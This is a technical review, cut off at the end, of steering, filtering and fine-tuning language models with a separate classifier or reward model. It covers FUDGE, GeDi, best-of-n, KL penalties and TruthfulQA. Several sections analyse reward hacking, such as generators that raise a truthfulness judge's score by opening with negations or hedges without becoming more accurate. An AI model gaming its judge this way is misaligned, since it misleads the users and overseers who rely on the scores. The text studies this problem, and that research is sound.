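# Guiding and filtering language models with a separate classifier: reward hacking, distribution shift and truthfulness

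## What it means to guide a language model with a separate classifier

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. On its own, it produces whatever its training made likely, which may be false or useless. One remedy is to add a second model, a classifier, that takes a piece of text and returns a number for how true, safe or helpful the text appears to be. Developers use that number to steer the first model as it writes, to discard its worse answers, or to retrain it. The best-known of these methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits with the success of ChatGPT.

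In this report, the generator is the language model whose output someone wants to improve. The judge is any separate learned model whose score is used to guide or train the generator, or to filter its output. It can be a small classifier, a "reward model" that rates answers, or another language model prompted to give a verdict.

### How the generator writes and how the judge scores

A generator works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The program then usually draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

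*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through a toy case in which a customer asks about a refund and the vocabulary has only four tokens: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, and deny the request. The softmax function turns their raw scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 into probabilities of 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%, so about one run in fifty denies the request. A setting called temperature divides the scores before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5 the top token's probability rises to 86.9%, and at 2.0 it falls to 45.3%.

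These probabilities, before any judge is applied, are the base distribution. Scoring every possible answer and keeping the best one is impossible because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>94</sup> continuations of twenty tokens, by Hydari and Iqbal's count. A judge therefore scores only the candidates that a search produces.

Developers usually build a judge by attaching a small output layer, which returns a single number, to an existing language model. Lambert describes two common ways of training it. The first uses answers labeled correct or incorrect and adjusts the model until its output, between 0 and 1, fits the labels. The output can then be read as an estimated probability that the answer is correct. The second uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person has marked the better one. The model gives each answer a score *r*, and training raises σ(*r*<sub>chosen</sub>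 − *r*<sub>rejected</sub>), the probability that the model assigns to the person's choice, where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. This probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to every score would not change it, and a score of 3 means little on its own.

The classifier's score is a prediction of the label that the people who produced the training data would have given. It is easy to misread as a measurement of truth or helpfulness.

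### Three uses, and why the judge is a separate model

In guided decoding, the classifier's score changes the next-token probabilities while the generator's weights stay fixed. In filtering or ranking, the generator finishes its answers first, and the system then uses the scores to block low-scoring answers or pick the best of several. In fine-tuning, the score becomes a reward, and training changes the generator's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

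Developers often can't improve the generator itself, because they can only reach it through another company's interface or because retraining costs too much. They can instead guide it with a separate classifier, which can be far smaller than the model it scores. The truthfulness classifier in *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) has 6.7 billion parameters, and it scored answers from a generator with 175 billion.

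Another, deeper reason is that a good answer may be easier to recognise than to produce. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues that anyone with a checker can make a generator by proposing candidates and testing each one, so the difference between the two tasks is the amount of search required. It adds that when the checker is an approximate judgement rather than an exact test, selecting with it raises the expected quality of the output but does not guarantee the quality of any single answer.

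For facts, a judge has a real but inconsistent advantage over a generator. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, fine-tuned eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could supply it, and further training on unrelated facts damaged their recall more than their ability to verify. With enough exposure, the gap mostly closed, which suggests that a judge helps less on well-covered facts unless it has information the generator lacks. When Davidson and colleagues rewrote the training text so that a fact had a new answer, the models produced the new answer but still accepted the old one as well, so a judge with this flaw would accept out-of-date answers.

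### How a score comes apart from what it was meant to measure

Reward hacking means scoring well with the judge by exploiting its errors instead of doing what the score was meant to measure. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) lists standard examples, including an agent in a racing game that spins in circles collecting points and never finishes the race.

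Over-optimisation is the stage at which the judge's score still rises while true quality falls. For example, a chatbot's answers may keep getting longer and more confident, and keep scoring better, without becoming more helpful. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised generator really has improved at getting high scores from the judge, but the score measures the intended task only imperfectly.

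Distribution shift is a difference between the text the classifier was trained on and the text it has to score. For example, a classifier trained on one-sentence answers might have to score a page-long essay.

KL divergence measures how far the guided or trained distribution *q* has moved from the base distribution *p*. It is the sum, over all possible outputs, of *q* × ln(*q*/*p*), in units called nats. In the refund example, a judge that always forced the most likely token would move the generator by ln(1/0.637), or about 0.45 nats, and one that always forced a denial would move it by about 4 nats. Researchers often plot quality against KL divergence because it measures how much optimisation has taken place, whatever the method.

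The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) connects these ideas. Early in optimisation, the judge's score and real quality rise together. Strong optimisation then pushes the generator towards kinds of text that were rare in the judge's training data, where the score depends mostly on superficial correlates of quality. On this account, the search for a high score itself causes the distribution shift. A judge can also be wrong on familiar text. If the people who labelled its training data favoured an authoritative tone, its scores will too.

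### Why truthfulness is the hard case

The classifier sees only a sentence, but whether a claim such as "coughing can stop a heart attack" is true depends on facts about the heart. A classifier built on a large language model can draw on the fair amount of knowledge in the model's weights. But training rewards the use of any feature of the text that goes with the label "true", not only knowledge. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) makes this point about natural text in general: truth is mixed up with style, topic and how often a claim appears, so a classifier trained on such text may track those.

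The standard benchmark is TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions by Lin and colleagues in 38 categories, including health, law and politics. The questions are meant to elicit what they call imitative falsehoods, false statements to which a model assigns high probability because people often write them. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues tested questions on GPT-3, discarded those it consistently got right and kept 437, then wrote another 380 without testing them on the model. In 2021 the best model gave true answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones.

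Those numbers are now out of date. In January 2025 the benchmark's creators released a two-choice version, which shows a model one correct and one incorrect answer. Their post, *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, reported that the strongest model tested was close to human level and that larger models no longer do worse. It also repeated that the benchmark covers only a narrow aspect of truthfulness.

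The benchmark counts an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, so a model that replied "No comment" to every question would be perfectly truthful. Lin and colleagues therefore had raters separately score whether an answer was informative, meaning that it reduced the uncertainty the question raised. The model with 58% true answers had only 21% that were both true and informative, while the human participant had 87%. A generator optimised for the "true" score alone can raise it considerably by declining to answer, so a reported gain in truthfulness means little without the informativeness score. *Truth Knows No Language*, which extends the benchmark beyond English, likewise found that informativeness plays a critical part in assessing truthfulness.

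Human rating is slow and expensive, so Lin and colleagues also trained a classifier, GPT-judge, to imitate their raters. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 6,900 reference answers and 15,500 model answers with human labels. To test how well it generalised, they left one family of models out of the training data. They report that GPT-judge agreed with the human labels on 90–96% of that family's answers. That is impressive, but the final classifier was trained on every question in the benchmark and was meant only to score answers to those questions. It was also weaker on unfamiliar forms of answer. When a prompt led GPT-3 to write at length, agreement fell to 80%. GPT-judge marked as false a person's reply that the ugly duckling, in the Hans Christian Andersen tale, becomes a beautiful swan. It was especially unreliable on qualified and indirect answers.

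A classifier can recover much of a truth label from style alone. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the old multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA with the question hidden, and the two-choice version was a response to that. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version by fitting a logistic regression to six surface features of each answer, covering negation, hedging, length and word variety. Without the question or any knowledge of the world, the regression told true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time, where chance is 50%. Most of the signal came from negation. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, against 6% of the false ones. Some of this difference is legitimate, since "No" is often the right reply to a question built on a misconception.

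In a follow-up experiment, Namjoo and colleagues trained nine classifiers on TruthfulQA, each a simple layer on top of a frozen language model, much as people build judges. They then wrote 131 new pairs with the cues reversed, so that the false answer was longer, hedged and opened with a negation, while the true one was a bare assertion. Five of the nine classifiers scored below chance, and the worst picked the true answer only 27% of the time. On 131 pairs written without regard to style, the same nine scored between 53% and 68%. Removing the pairs with the most cues from the training data significantly improved five of the nine on the reversed set. The classifiers had therefore learned something about truth, but also a good deal about how true answers in one dataset tend to sound. A generator rewarded by one of them could raise its score by opening with "No" and adding a hedge.

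### What would count as an independent check

In October 2021, ryan_greenblatt proposed one of the simplest possible schemes in the LessWrong post *Naive self-supervised approaches to truthful AI*. A language model answers questions, a copy of the same model classifies the answers as truthful or not, and the first model is trained to give more answers that the copy classifies as truthful. The scheme needs no human labels. He expected little from it, and suspected that the model would mostly change how its answers sounded so that the copy would classify them as truthful. He also wondered whether any real improvement would extend beyond the training questions. One commenter had heard of similar unpublished experiments that did help.

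Suppose the share of answers judged "truthful" in the experiment rises from 60% to 90%. The increase would look the same whether the model had become more truthful or had only learned to sound truthful. Every method that uses a learned judge raises the same question of whether a gain in the judge's score is also a gain on a check that the judge had no part in.

Such a check first needs different data. Lambert recounts an experiment in which researchers split a set of human preferences in half, trained a judge on each half, and trained a generator against one of the judges. After roughly 150,000 training samples, further gains on the training judge stopped carrying over to the held-out judge. This is a useful but limited warning, because both halves came from the same preference dataset. If its raters shared a taste for confident prose, both judges would learn it, and the held-out judge would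 not detect a generator exploiting it.

The check therefore also needs to make different errors from the original judge's. A new dataset doesn't ensure this if the same judge labels it, because a reward signal from an AI judge inherits that judge's blind spots, as Wang and colleagues point out.

Finally, the check must have played no part in training or selection. Its role in selection is easier to overlook. A researcher who tries twenty settings and reports the one with the best benchmark result has used the benchmark to select a setting, even though the generator never trained on it.

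If a generator has been fine-tuned on GPT-judge's scores, GPT-judge's scores for that generator are almost no evidence of its truthfulness. A new classifier trained on the same TruthfulQA labels gives only slightly better evidence. People who check each claim against a reliable source give much better evidence, as long as nobody used their ratings to choose the model. People also make mistakes. When Lin and colleagues asked an outside researcher to pick the true answer from pairs of their reference answers, the researcher disagreed with them on 7% of the questions.

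## Steering generation one token at a time

Guided decoding uses the classifier while the language model is still generating its answer. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new information, gives how much the classifier's score should change the probability of each possible next token.

### Bayes' rule and FUDGE

Suppose someone wants formal text. The generator supplies the probability of each next token given the prefix, meaning everything written so far. The user wants the probability of each next token given the prefix and given that the finished text turns out formal. There are two ways to write the chance that a particular token comes next and the text also turns out formal:

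P(token | prefix) × P(formal | prefix + token) = P(formal | prefix) × P(token | prefix, formal)

P(formal | prefix) is the same for every candidate token, so it only rescales the result. Dropping it leaves the rule for guided decoding, which holds for any attribute (∝ means "is proportional to"):

P(token | prefix, attribute) ∝ P(token | prefix) × P(attribute | prefix + token)

The generator already provides the first factor, and the judge has to provide the second. The second factor is about the finished text, but the judge has only a fragment of it.

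*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) builds directly on this rule. It trains a classifier on every prefix of each labelled text, and gives each prefix the label of the full text. A formal letter of 100 tokens becomes 100 training examples, all labelled formal, including the one that consists of a single token. Informal texts often open with the same token, so the classifier fits the data best by returning the share of texts with that opening that end up formal, which is the factor the rule requires.

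To choose each token, the program takes the generator's 200 most likely next tokens and appends each one separately to the prefix. The judge scores the 200 extended prefixes. The program multiplies each score by the generator's probability for that token, divides each product by the sum of all 200, and samples a token from the resulting probabilities.

Suppose three candidate tokens have base probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and judge scores of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. Multiplying each probability by its score gives 0.12, 0.18 and 0.09, which add up to 0.39. Dividing by 0.39 gives about 0.31, 0.46 and 0.23, so the second token becomes more likely than the first. The sum of 0.39 also estimates how often the generator would produce the attribute from this point without guidance.

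If the judge's probabilities were exactly right and the program scored every token, this procedure would produce the same distribution as drawing complete texts and throwing away those without the attribute. It would do this without discarding any drafts or changing anything else about the writing.

Yang and Klein tested FUDGE on completing rhymed couplets, where a rule-based program could check metre, rhyme and sentence ending. Given 154 opening lines from Shakespeare, the unguided generator never succeeded, a fine-tuned one succeeded 21% of the time, and FUDGE succeeded 44% of the time. One prompt required a rhyme with "fear" on the tenth syllable, and the guided model wrote "pretty clear" where "clear" alone would have put the rhyme too early. These results are good evidence because the program checks the rules that define success, while FUDGE's classifier only learns to approximate them.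 The constraint reduced fluency, however. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is according to another language model, rose from 44 to 71.

### Turning up the strength

A user who wants stronger guidance can raise the judge's factor to a power ω. Setting ω to 0 switches the judge off, and setting it to 1 gives Bayes' rule. The table below shows the results for the same three tokens, and its last column shows how far each setting moves this single choice from the base distribution.

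| ω | Base 0.6, judge 0.2 | Base 0.3, judge 0.6 | Base 0.1, judge 0.9 | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 1.18 |

At ω = 4, the token to which the generator gave the lowest probability becomes the most likely. The exponent also amplifies the judge's errors. If the judge scores a token 1.5 times too high, that token gets about five times the weight it should at ω = 4. Yang and Klein note that adjusting the strength is trivial but departs from the Bayesian rule, and they do not adjust it. Most other methods have a strength setting, and users normally turn it up.

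### From gradients to value functions

FUDGE had a predecessor that changed the generator's internal state instead of its output probabilities. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, or PPLM, used a judge as simple as a list of topic words or a single layer on top of the generator. A transformer, the usual design for language models, stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens, which it consults when predicting the next one. Call this store *H*. PPLM computes the gradient *g* of log P(attribute | *H*), the direction in which a small change to *H* raises the judge's score fastest, and applies the update

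*H* ← *H* + α *g* / ‖*g*‖<sup>γ</sup>

where α sets the size of the step and γ controls how far the gradient's length affects it. After 3 to 10 such steps the generator predicts the next token from the altered store.

Dathathri and colleagues warned that unrestrained steering quickly produces "unrealistic adversarial or fooling examples", an older description of reward hacking. To limit this, they penalized KL divergence from the unmodified model and blended the modified and original probabilities before sampling each token.

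PPLM was also slow. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, got the judge's scores far more cheaply by using a small language model that can write in two modes, for example positive and negative reviews. For each mode, one pass through this model gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. With the two modes equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule turns these into a classification:

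P(positive | text) = P(text | positive) / [P(text | positive) + P(text | negative)]

Like FUDGE, GeDi multiplies the generator's probability for each token by the probability that the text has the desired attribute, but it raises the second probability to a power ω greater than 1. To get that second probability, GeDi runs a language model twice, conditioned once on the desired attribute and once on its opposite. These two passes score the whole vocabulary, whereas an ordinary classifier would need a pass for each token. Comparing them also cancels out whatever they share, so if a model trained on film reviews makes "cinematic" likely in both, GeDi doesn't favor the word. With the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT2-XL as the generator, Krause and colleagues measured 0.060 seconds per token without guidance, 0.095 with GeDi and 3.116 with PPLM.

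Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, replaced the probability with a reward ρ between 0 and 1 and added it to the generator's raw scores *z*:

new probabilities = softmax(*z* + βρ)

This method multiplies each token's probability by e<sup>βρ</sup> before rescaling. It resembles the Bayesian product but penalizes low scores less. A score of zero rules a token out under Bayes' rule, but here it lowers the token's probability relative to any other token's by at most a factor of e<sup>β</sup>. As before, training gives each fragment the final label, with later fragments weighted more heavily.

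Deng and Raffel's sentiment experiment had a weak check. The classifier that measured how positive the output was had been fine-tuned on film reviews that were also used to train the judge guiding generation. Deng and Raffel note that two of the fine-tuned rivals used the measuring classifier itself in training. The comparison between methods may be fair, but it is poor evidence that a reader would find any of the texts more positive.

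In the same month Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, gave the fragment's score a precise meaning. Their value function *V* is the average reward that the finished answer would get if the unguided generator completed it from the current point. The update is

new probability ∝ base probability × e<sup>λ*V*(prefix + token)</sup>

They proved that this is the best choice for a single token, where "best" means that it maximizes λ times the expected gain in *V*, minus the KL divergence from the generator. They also showed that FUDGE's training recipe, applied to the generator's own samples, leads to the same *V*.

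Token-by-token guidance with *V* improved helpfulness and harmlessness only a little, as rated by a larger language model. A blockwise version, which repeatedly draws several continuations of, for example, 32 tokens and keeps the one with the highest value, did much better. It still did not match best-of-n, which draws *n* complete answers and returns the one the judge scores highest. A likely reason is that the fragment scorers were less accurate than the reward model they came from. On held-out human preferences between finished answers, they picked the preferred answer 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model.

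Work in 2026 keeps the same update but changes the source of the score. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) writes the update as log-probability plus a weighted reward, and adds a way to set the balance between reward and a safety cost. *UniARM* (2026) combines several preferences in one judge. It builds on judges that, like GeDi's, are language models and so score next tokens directly. In *LLMdoctor* (2026), a small "doctor" model trained on token-level rewards guides a large frozen "patient" model. The survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) treats classifier guidance as one of two main families of guided decoding and covers its spread to models that describe images.

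### Scoring half a sentence

Most reward models are trained on complete answers, but guided decoding needs scores for fragments such as "Coughing can", which is neither true nor false. Using an ordinary reward model for this therefore causes a distribution shift from the first token.

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, proved that a judge trained in the usual way, on preference pairs of finished answers, may give fragments any score, because those scores don't affect the training objective. In their extreme example, every fragment scores zero and the full reward comes with the last token. Every candidate before that gets the same multiplier, e<sup>0</sup> = 1, so the "guided" text is the generator's ordinary text up to its final token.

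The theorem describes the worst case that training permits, and real judges do better. Rashid and colleagues tested ARGS, an earlier method by Khanov and colleagues that uses a judge of full answers to score fragments. On summaries of Reddit posts, ARGS raised the average reward from −0.11 to 1.57, as measured by a different reward model from the one that guided the text. So the fragment scores contained useful information, though less than they could have.

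Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixNLI*, directly measured the loss in performance for judges that check whether a summary agrees with its source. They used F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of errors a judge catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. On the first third of a sentence, a judge trained on full texts scored 4.9. After further training on fragments, the same judge scored 27.0, which is far better but still poor.

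Rashid and colleagues also trained on fragments to address this. They cut the preferred and rejected answers at the same point and trained the judge to score the preferred answer's fragment higher. This raised the average reward on summaries to 2.36, slightly above the 2.2 for best-of-n with ten drafts. On dialogue, the average reward reached only −0.88, compared with 0.17 for best-of-n.

They also tried English-to-German translation, using a metric that compares the output with a reference translation and doesn't involve the judge. Unguided output scored 31.7, ARGS 29.4, and output guided by the fragment-trained judge 33.2. The theory predicts this order, but the standard errors are about 3.5, so the differences could easily be noise.

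Training a judge on fragments requires deciding what a fragment's score should mean, because the same opening can lead to good and bad answers. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which opening A leads to an answer with reward 6 half the time and −6 the other half, while opening B always leads to an answer with reward 4. Controlled Decoding scores openings by average reward, so A gets 0 and B gets 4, and guidance favours B even though the best answer starts with A. The paper's method, FaRMA, scores an opening by its best completion, so A gets 6 and B gets 4. It avoids searching through all completions by training the judge so that each fragment's score equals the highest score among its one-token extensions.

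They argue that a fragment's value should not depend on the generator, since the generator is what needs improving. This seems too strong, because the generator still has to write the rest of the answer. Whether A is worth the risk depends on how firmly later guidance will steer the generator away from the −6.

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact score for this kind of guidance as the average, over the generator's completions, of e raised to the reward times the guidance strength. At strength 1, A scores about 202 and B about 55. At strength 0.1, B scores higher, at about 1.49 compared with about 1.19 for A. Scoring by the best completion amounts to assuming very strong guidance. It also takes a maximum over an enormous number of possible texts, so if the judge is imperfect, the top-scoring text may well be one that it overrates.

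### How small errors add up

Even a good fragment judge makes small errors, and guided decoding applies them at every token. Rohatgi and colleagues illustrate this with a generator that writes the letters *a*, *b* and *c* at random, where the goal is text without *c*. Correct guidance would choose *a* and *b* equally often. If the judge overrates any text ending in *a* by 10%, the chance of *a* rises from 50% to 52.4% at each step. This is hard to notice in a short text, but over 10,000 letters it produces about 5,240 *a*s instead of 5,000, when chance alone would vary the count by only about 50. Almost every text guided by this judge therefore contains a number of *a*s that correct guidance would almost never produce.

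A delay can be just as harmful. In the second example, the judge's score for a fragment reflects everything except its latest token, so every candidate gets the same score and guidance has no effect. Something similar could happen with facts if the judge could recognise a wrong name only after the token that completed it.

One remedy lets the program delete tokens as well as add them. At each step it may remove the last token, and is likely to when all the continuations score badly compared with the current fragment. If the scores for complete answers are exact and those for fragments are off by at most a bounded factor, the finished texts converge on the correct distribution. The number of steps grows roughly with the square of the text's length. The experiments were small and covered tasks such as matching brackets and writing short Python tests. A learned truthfulness judge does not provide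 the exact scores that are available for bracket matching.

### The cost in computation

In the basic method, the judge has to score every candidate at every step. Deng and Raffel reduce the computation by using a judge that processes text only from left to right, so it can reuse its stored computation for the prefix and process just the new token. For *k* candidates and a text of *m* tokens, this reduces the number of tokens processed from the order of *km*² to *km*. The remaining overhead depends on the judge's size relative to the language model's. With a small GPT-2 as judge, guidance multiplied the computation needed to run GPT-2 Large by 3.4, but only by 1.03 for the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA.

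FaRMA instead reduces the number of calls to the judge, which scores the whole vocabulary at once, as GeDi does. In Rashid and colleagues' 2025 tests, a summary took about 53 calls, while earlier methods needed nearly 600. Writing 100 summaries took 5 minutes, compared with about 30 for the earlier methods and 2 without guidance.

Limited access to the generator can be a bigger obstacle than the added computation. Guided decoding needs the generator's next-token probabilities, and Harary and colleagues note that their method can't run on commercial models that don't expose them. PPLM also needs the generator's internal state, and FUDGE requires the judge and the generator to divide text into the same tokens. A developer who receives only finished text has to filter or rank it instead.

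### Steering towards true statements

The fragment-trained judge by Harary and colleagues comes close to guiding for truth, although it checks agreement with a supplied document rather than with the world. It counts a fragment as acceptable if some sensible completion would agree with the source. When the judge gives a candidate token a probability *p* below 0.5, the program lowers that token's raw score by adding λ log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is negative. It leaves the other candidates' scores unchanged.

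On a set of news articles, this raised the share of summary sentences supported by the source from 66.7% to 74.8% for a one-billion-parameter Llama model, and from 81.5% to 87.0% for an eight-billion-parameter one. These figures come from a separate checking model that was not used in the guidance. GPT-4.1 also rated the guided summaries as more faithful, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. GPT-4 had marked errors and written examples for the judge's training data, and GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 may miss the same errors. Generation took up to 2.9 times as long with the small model and 1.4 times as long with the large one.

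Another way round the partial-text problem is to guide whole statements. An unpublished student project at Columbia University did this with Llama-2-7B. Kallala, Tsai and Xu, in *Classifier guided Beam-Search to reduce Large Language Model's hallucinative behavior*, had the model write several factual statements before answering a question. Beam search keeps a handful of partial texts alive and extends each with several candidates. Here each candidate was a full statement *s*, with the score

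*S*(*s*) = P(*s*)<sup>λ</sup> × *C*(*s*)<sup>1−λ</sup>

*P* is the generator's probability for the statement, and *C* is a probe's estimate of the probability that the statement is true. A probe is a small classifier that reads the generator's internal activations instead of its text. With λ at 0.5, the score ranks candidates in the same order as the Bayesian product. The program turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to sample a candidate.

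Guidance raised multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA only slightly, from 33.6% to 34.5% in the best version, or about seven questions if the test used all 817. Adding a large set of fact-checking claims to the probe's training data lowered the score to 31.8% with one probe and 32.7% with three averaged, both below the unguided model. Kallala and colleagues give no error bars for these comparisons.

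Of the three benchmarks, StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, showed the biggest gain, from 65.1% to 68.9%. But the probe's training data included about 6,000 true statements from the StrategyQA corpus, and the 68.9% was the best of four temperature settings tried on that same benchmark. On CommonsenseQA, where each question has five options, the unguided model scored 19.4%, no better than guessing.

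## Filtering, ranking and fine-tuning with a classifier's scores

Filtering and ranking avoid the problem of scoring fragments and don't require token probabilities. The simplest method is a filter, which blocks any answer whose score is on the wrong side of a threshold. The system then shows a refusal or generates another answer.

### What gets through a filter

The share of bad answers among those that pass depends on the generator as well as the judge. If a share *b* of the generator's answers are bad, and the filter passes a share *f* of the bad answers and a share *g* of the good ones, then

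bad share of what passes = *bf* / (*bf* + (1 − *b*)*g*)

Suppose a generator gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them false, and the filter passes 95% of the true answers and 10% of the false ones. Users then see 760 true answers and 20 false ones, so 2.6% of the answers they see are false. Now suppose the false answers change, perhaps because a new version of the generator states them more confidently, and the filter passes 60% of them. Users then see 880 answers, of which 120, or 13.6%, are false, even though the filter and its threshold are the same and the generator is wrong as often as before. A developer who watched only the pass rate would see it rise from 78% to 88% and would not see that a larger share of the answers reaching users were false.

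A judge's error rates on a test set therefore hold only for answers like those in the test set. Retries don't help much either. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that drawing again after each rejection can't raise accuracy above the share of correct answers among those that pass, however many retries are allowed. The problem is worst on hard questions. If the generator is right only 1% of the time on a question, and the filter has the original error rates of the example, about 91% of the answers that pass are false.

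Stroebl and colleagues tested this on code. They filtered programs with the ordinary unit tests (short checks of a program's output) from two coding benchmarks, then checked the results independently with a much larger set of hidden tests. Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the ordinary tests but failed the hidden ones. Several of them could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. When the researchers penalized each wrong program that got through, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and could be zero for a weak model, even with no penalty for the attempts themselves. They add that these gaps would not have shown up if the same tests had served as both filter and benchmark. The argument applies to any filter that sometimes passes a wrong answer, so it covers learned judges as well as unit tests.

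### Best-of-n

Ranking needs no threshold. Best-of-n, which returns the judge's favourite of *n* independent draws, always delivers something, even when all *n* answers are false.

The standard formula for how far this moves the output from the base distribution is

KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

The derivation replaces each answer's score with its percentile *u*, the share of the generator's answers that score lower. A single draw is equally likely to land at any percentile, so its density is 1. The best of *n* draws lands below *u* only if all of them do, which has probability *u*<sup>*n*</sup>, so its density is *nu*<sup>*n*−1</sup>. The KL divergence is the average of ln(*nu*<sup>*n*−1</sup>) over the answers that best-of-n returns. Among those answers, ln *u* averages −1/*n*, so the divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. For *n* = 16, this is about 1.84 nats.

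The derivation assumes that scores never tie and that no single answer has a probability above zero. Real answers are strings of tokens, and each string has some probability, but many papers still treated the formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence. In their example, a generator has two equally likely outputs and the judge prefers one. Best-of-16 returns the preferred output almost every time. The true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula keeps growing with *n*.

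They also show that if no answer has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2*n*(*n* − 1)δ. With *n* = 16 and no answer more likely than one in a million, the error is less than 0.0005 nats. The formula is therefore nearly exact for paragraphs but can be badly wrong for one-word factual answers. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the bound to a more general setting and to other measures of divergence.

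Beirami and colleagues proved another limit. If a judge compares the best-of-*n* answer it selected with a fresh single draw, it prefers the best-of-*n* answer at most *n*/(*n* + 1) of the time, because the highest-scoring of *n* + 1 draws is equally likely to be any of them. For *n* = 16 this limit is 94%. A published 94% preference by a judge for its own selections therefore follows from arithmetic, and would be just as high if the judge scored answers at random.

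OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a 2022 post on optimising learned scores, gives −ln(pass rate) as the matching formula for the divergence of a filter that redraws until an answer passes. For the filter in the example above, the divergence is only 0.25 nats. For a filter that passes only the top sixteenth of answers, it is 2.77 nats. That is higher than for best-of-16, because the best of sixteen draws often falls outside the top sixteenth.

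The same post reports that best-of-4 was enough for a significant gain in human preferences for WebGPT, a model that searched the web to answer questions. Best-of-64 beat the version fine-tuned by reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because drawing 64 answers let the model visit many more websites. But the divergence from the original model grows only with the logarithm of *n*. In tasks such as summarisation, OpenAI could typically reach about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before true quality began to fall, and best-of-n would need about 60,000 draws to reach the same divergence. As *n* grows, the highest-scoring answer is also more likely to be one that the judge overrates.

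### Fine-tuning on the judge's scores

Best-of-n generates *n* answers for every one it returns. Fine-tuning instead uses extra computation during training, so that a single answer generated later tends to score well.

One way to use a judge's scores is to train on filtered samples. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes such a pipeline for chat characters that talk with the public. A model writes several answers to each prompt, and the highest-scoring one joins the training set only if its score also clears a threshold. The developers then train the generator to reproduce the selected answers. False answers that the judge scores highly enough also become training examples, and Stroebl and colleagues warn that this limits what the method can achieve without a better generator or a more accurate judge.

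Reinforcement learning uses the scores directly as rewards. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, samples a group of answers to each prompt and rewards each answer according to how its score compares with the others' scores.

If the score is the only objective, the best possible generator writes nothing but the single highest-scoring text. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse, and point out that it would happen even with a perfect judge. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the base distribution. Writing *p* for the base distribution, *q* for the fine-tuned one and *r* for the judge's score, training tries to maximise

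average of *r* under *q* − β × KL(*q* from *p*)

where β sets the price of each nat. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: it preserves variety, and it keeps the generator near the text on which the judge is accurate.

The best *q* has an exact form. Define a distribution *q*\* by multiplying each answer's base probability by e<sup>*r*/β</sup> and dividing by a constant *Z* that makes the total 1:

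*q*\*(answer) = *p*(answer) × e<sup>*r*(answer)/β</sup> / *Z*

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives *r* = β ln(*q*\*/*p*) + β ln *Z*. The penalty is β times the average of ln(*q*/*p*) under *q*. Putting both into the objective, the terms in ln *p* cancel and leave

β ln *Z* − β × KL(*q* from *q*\*)

The first term doesn't depend on *q*. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the maximum is at *q* = *q*\*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats this proof in work on simulating reinforcement learning for agents whose weights developers can't change.

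A small β amplifies the judge's errors, as a high exponent does in guided decoding. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the judge overrates a false answer by 0.3. Relative to a correctly scored answer, the false one gets 1.35 times the weight it should have when β is 1, and about 20 times when β is 0.1.

### Training on ranked pairs

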